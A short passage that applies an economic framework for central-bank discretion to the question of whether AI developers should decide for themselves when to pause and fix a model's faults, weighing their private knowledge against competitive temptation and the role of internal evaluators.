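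Athey and colleagues' test for how much discretion a central bank should have, which weighs its private knowledge against its temptation, may also apply to AI developers. Developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, which is a good argument for letting them decide when to stop and fix a fault. But a developer that thinks the next model could decide the race may be so tempted to continue that it should have no discretion, like the most tempted bank in the earlier example. Evaluators inside the company would further weaken the case for discretion, because they would know much of what the developer knows without the same reason to continue.
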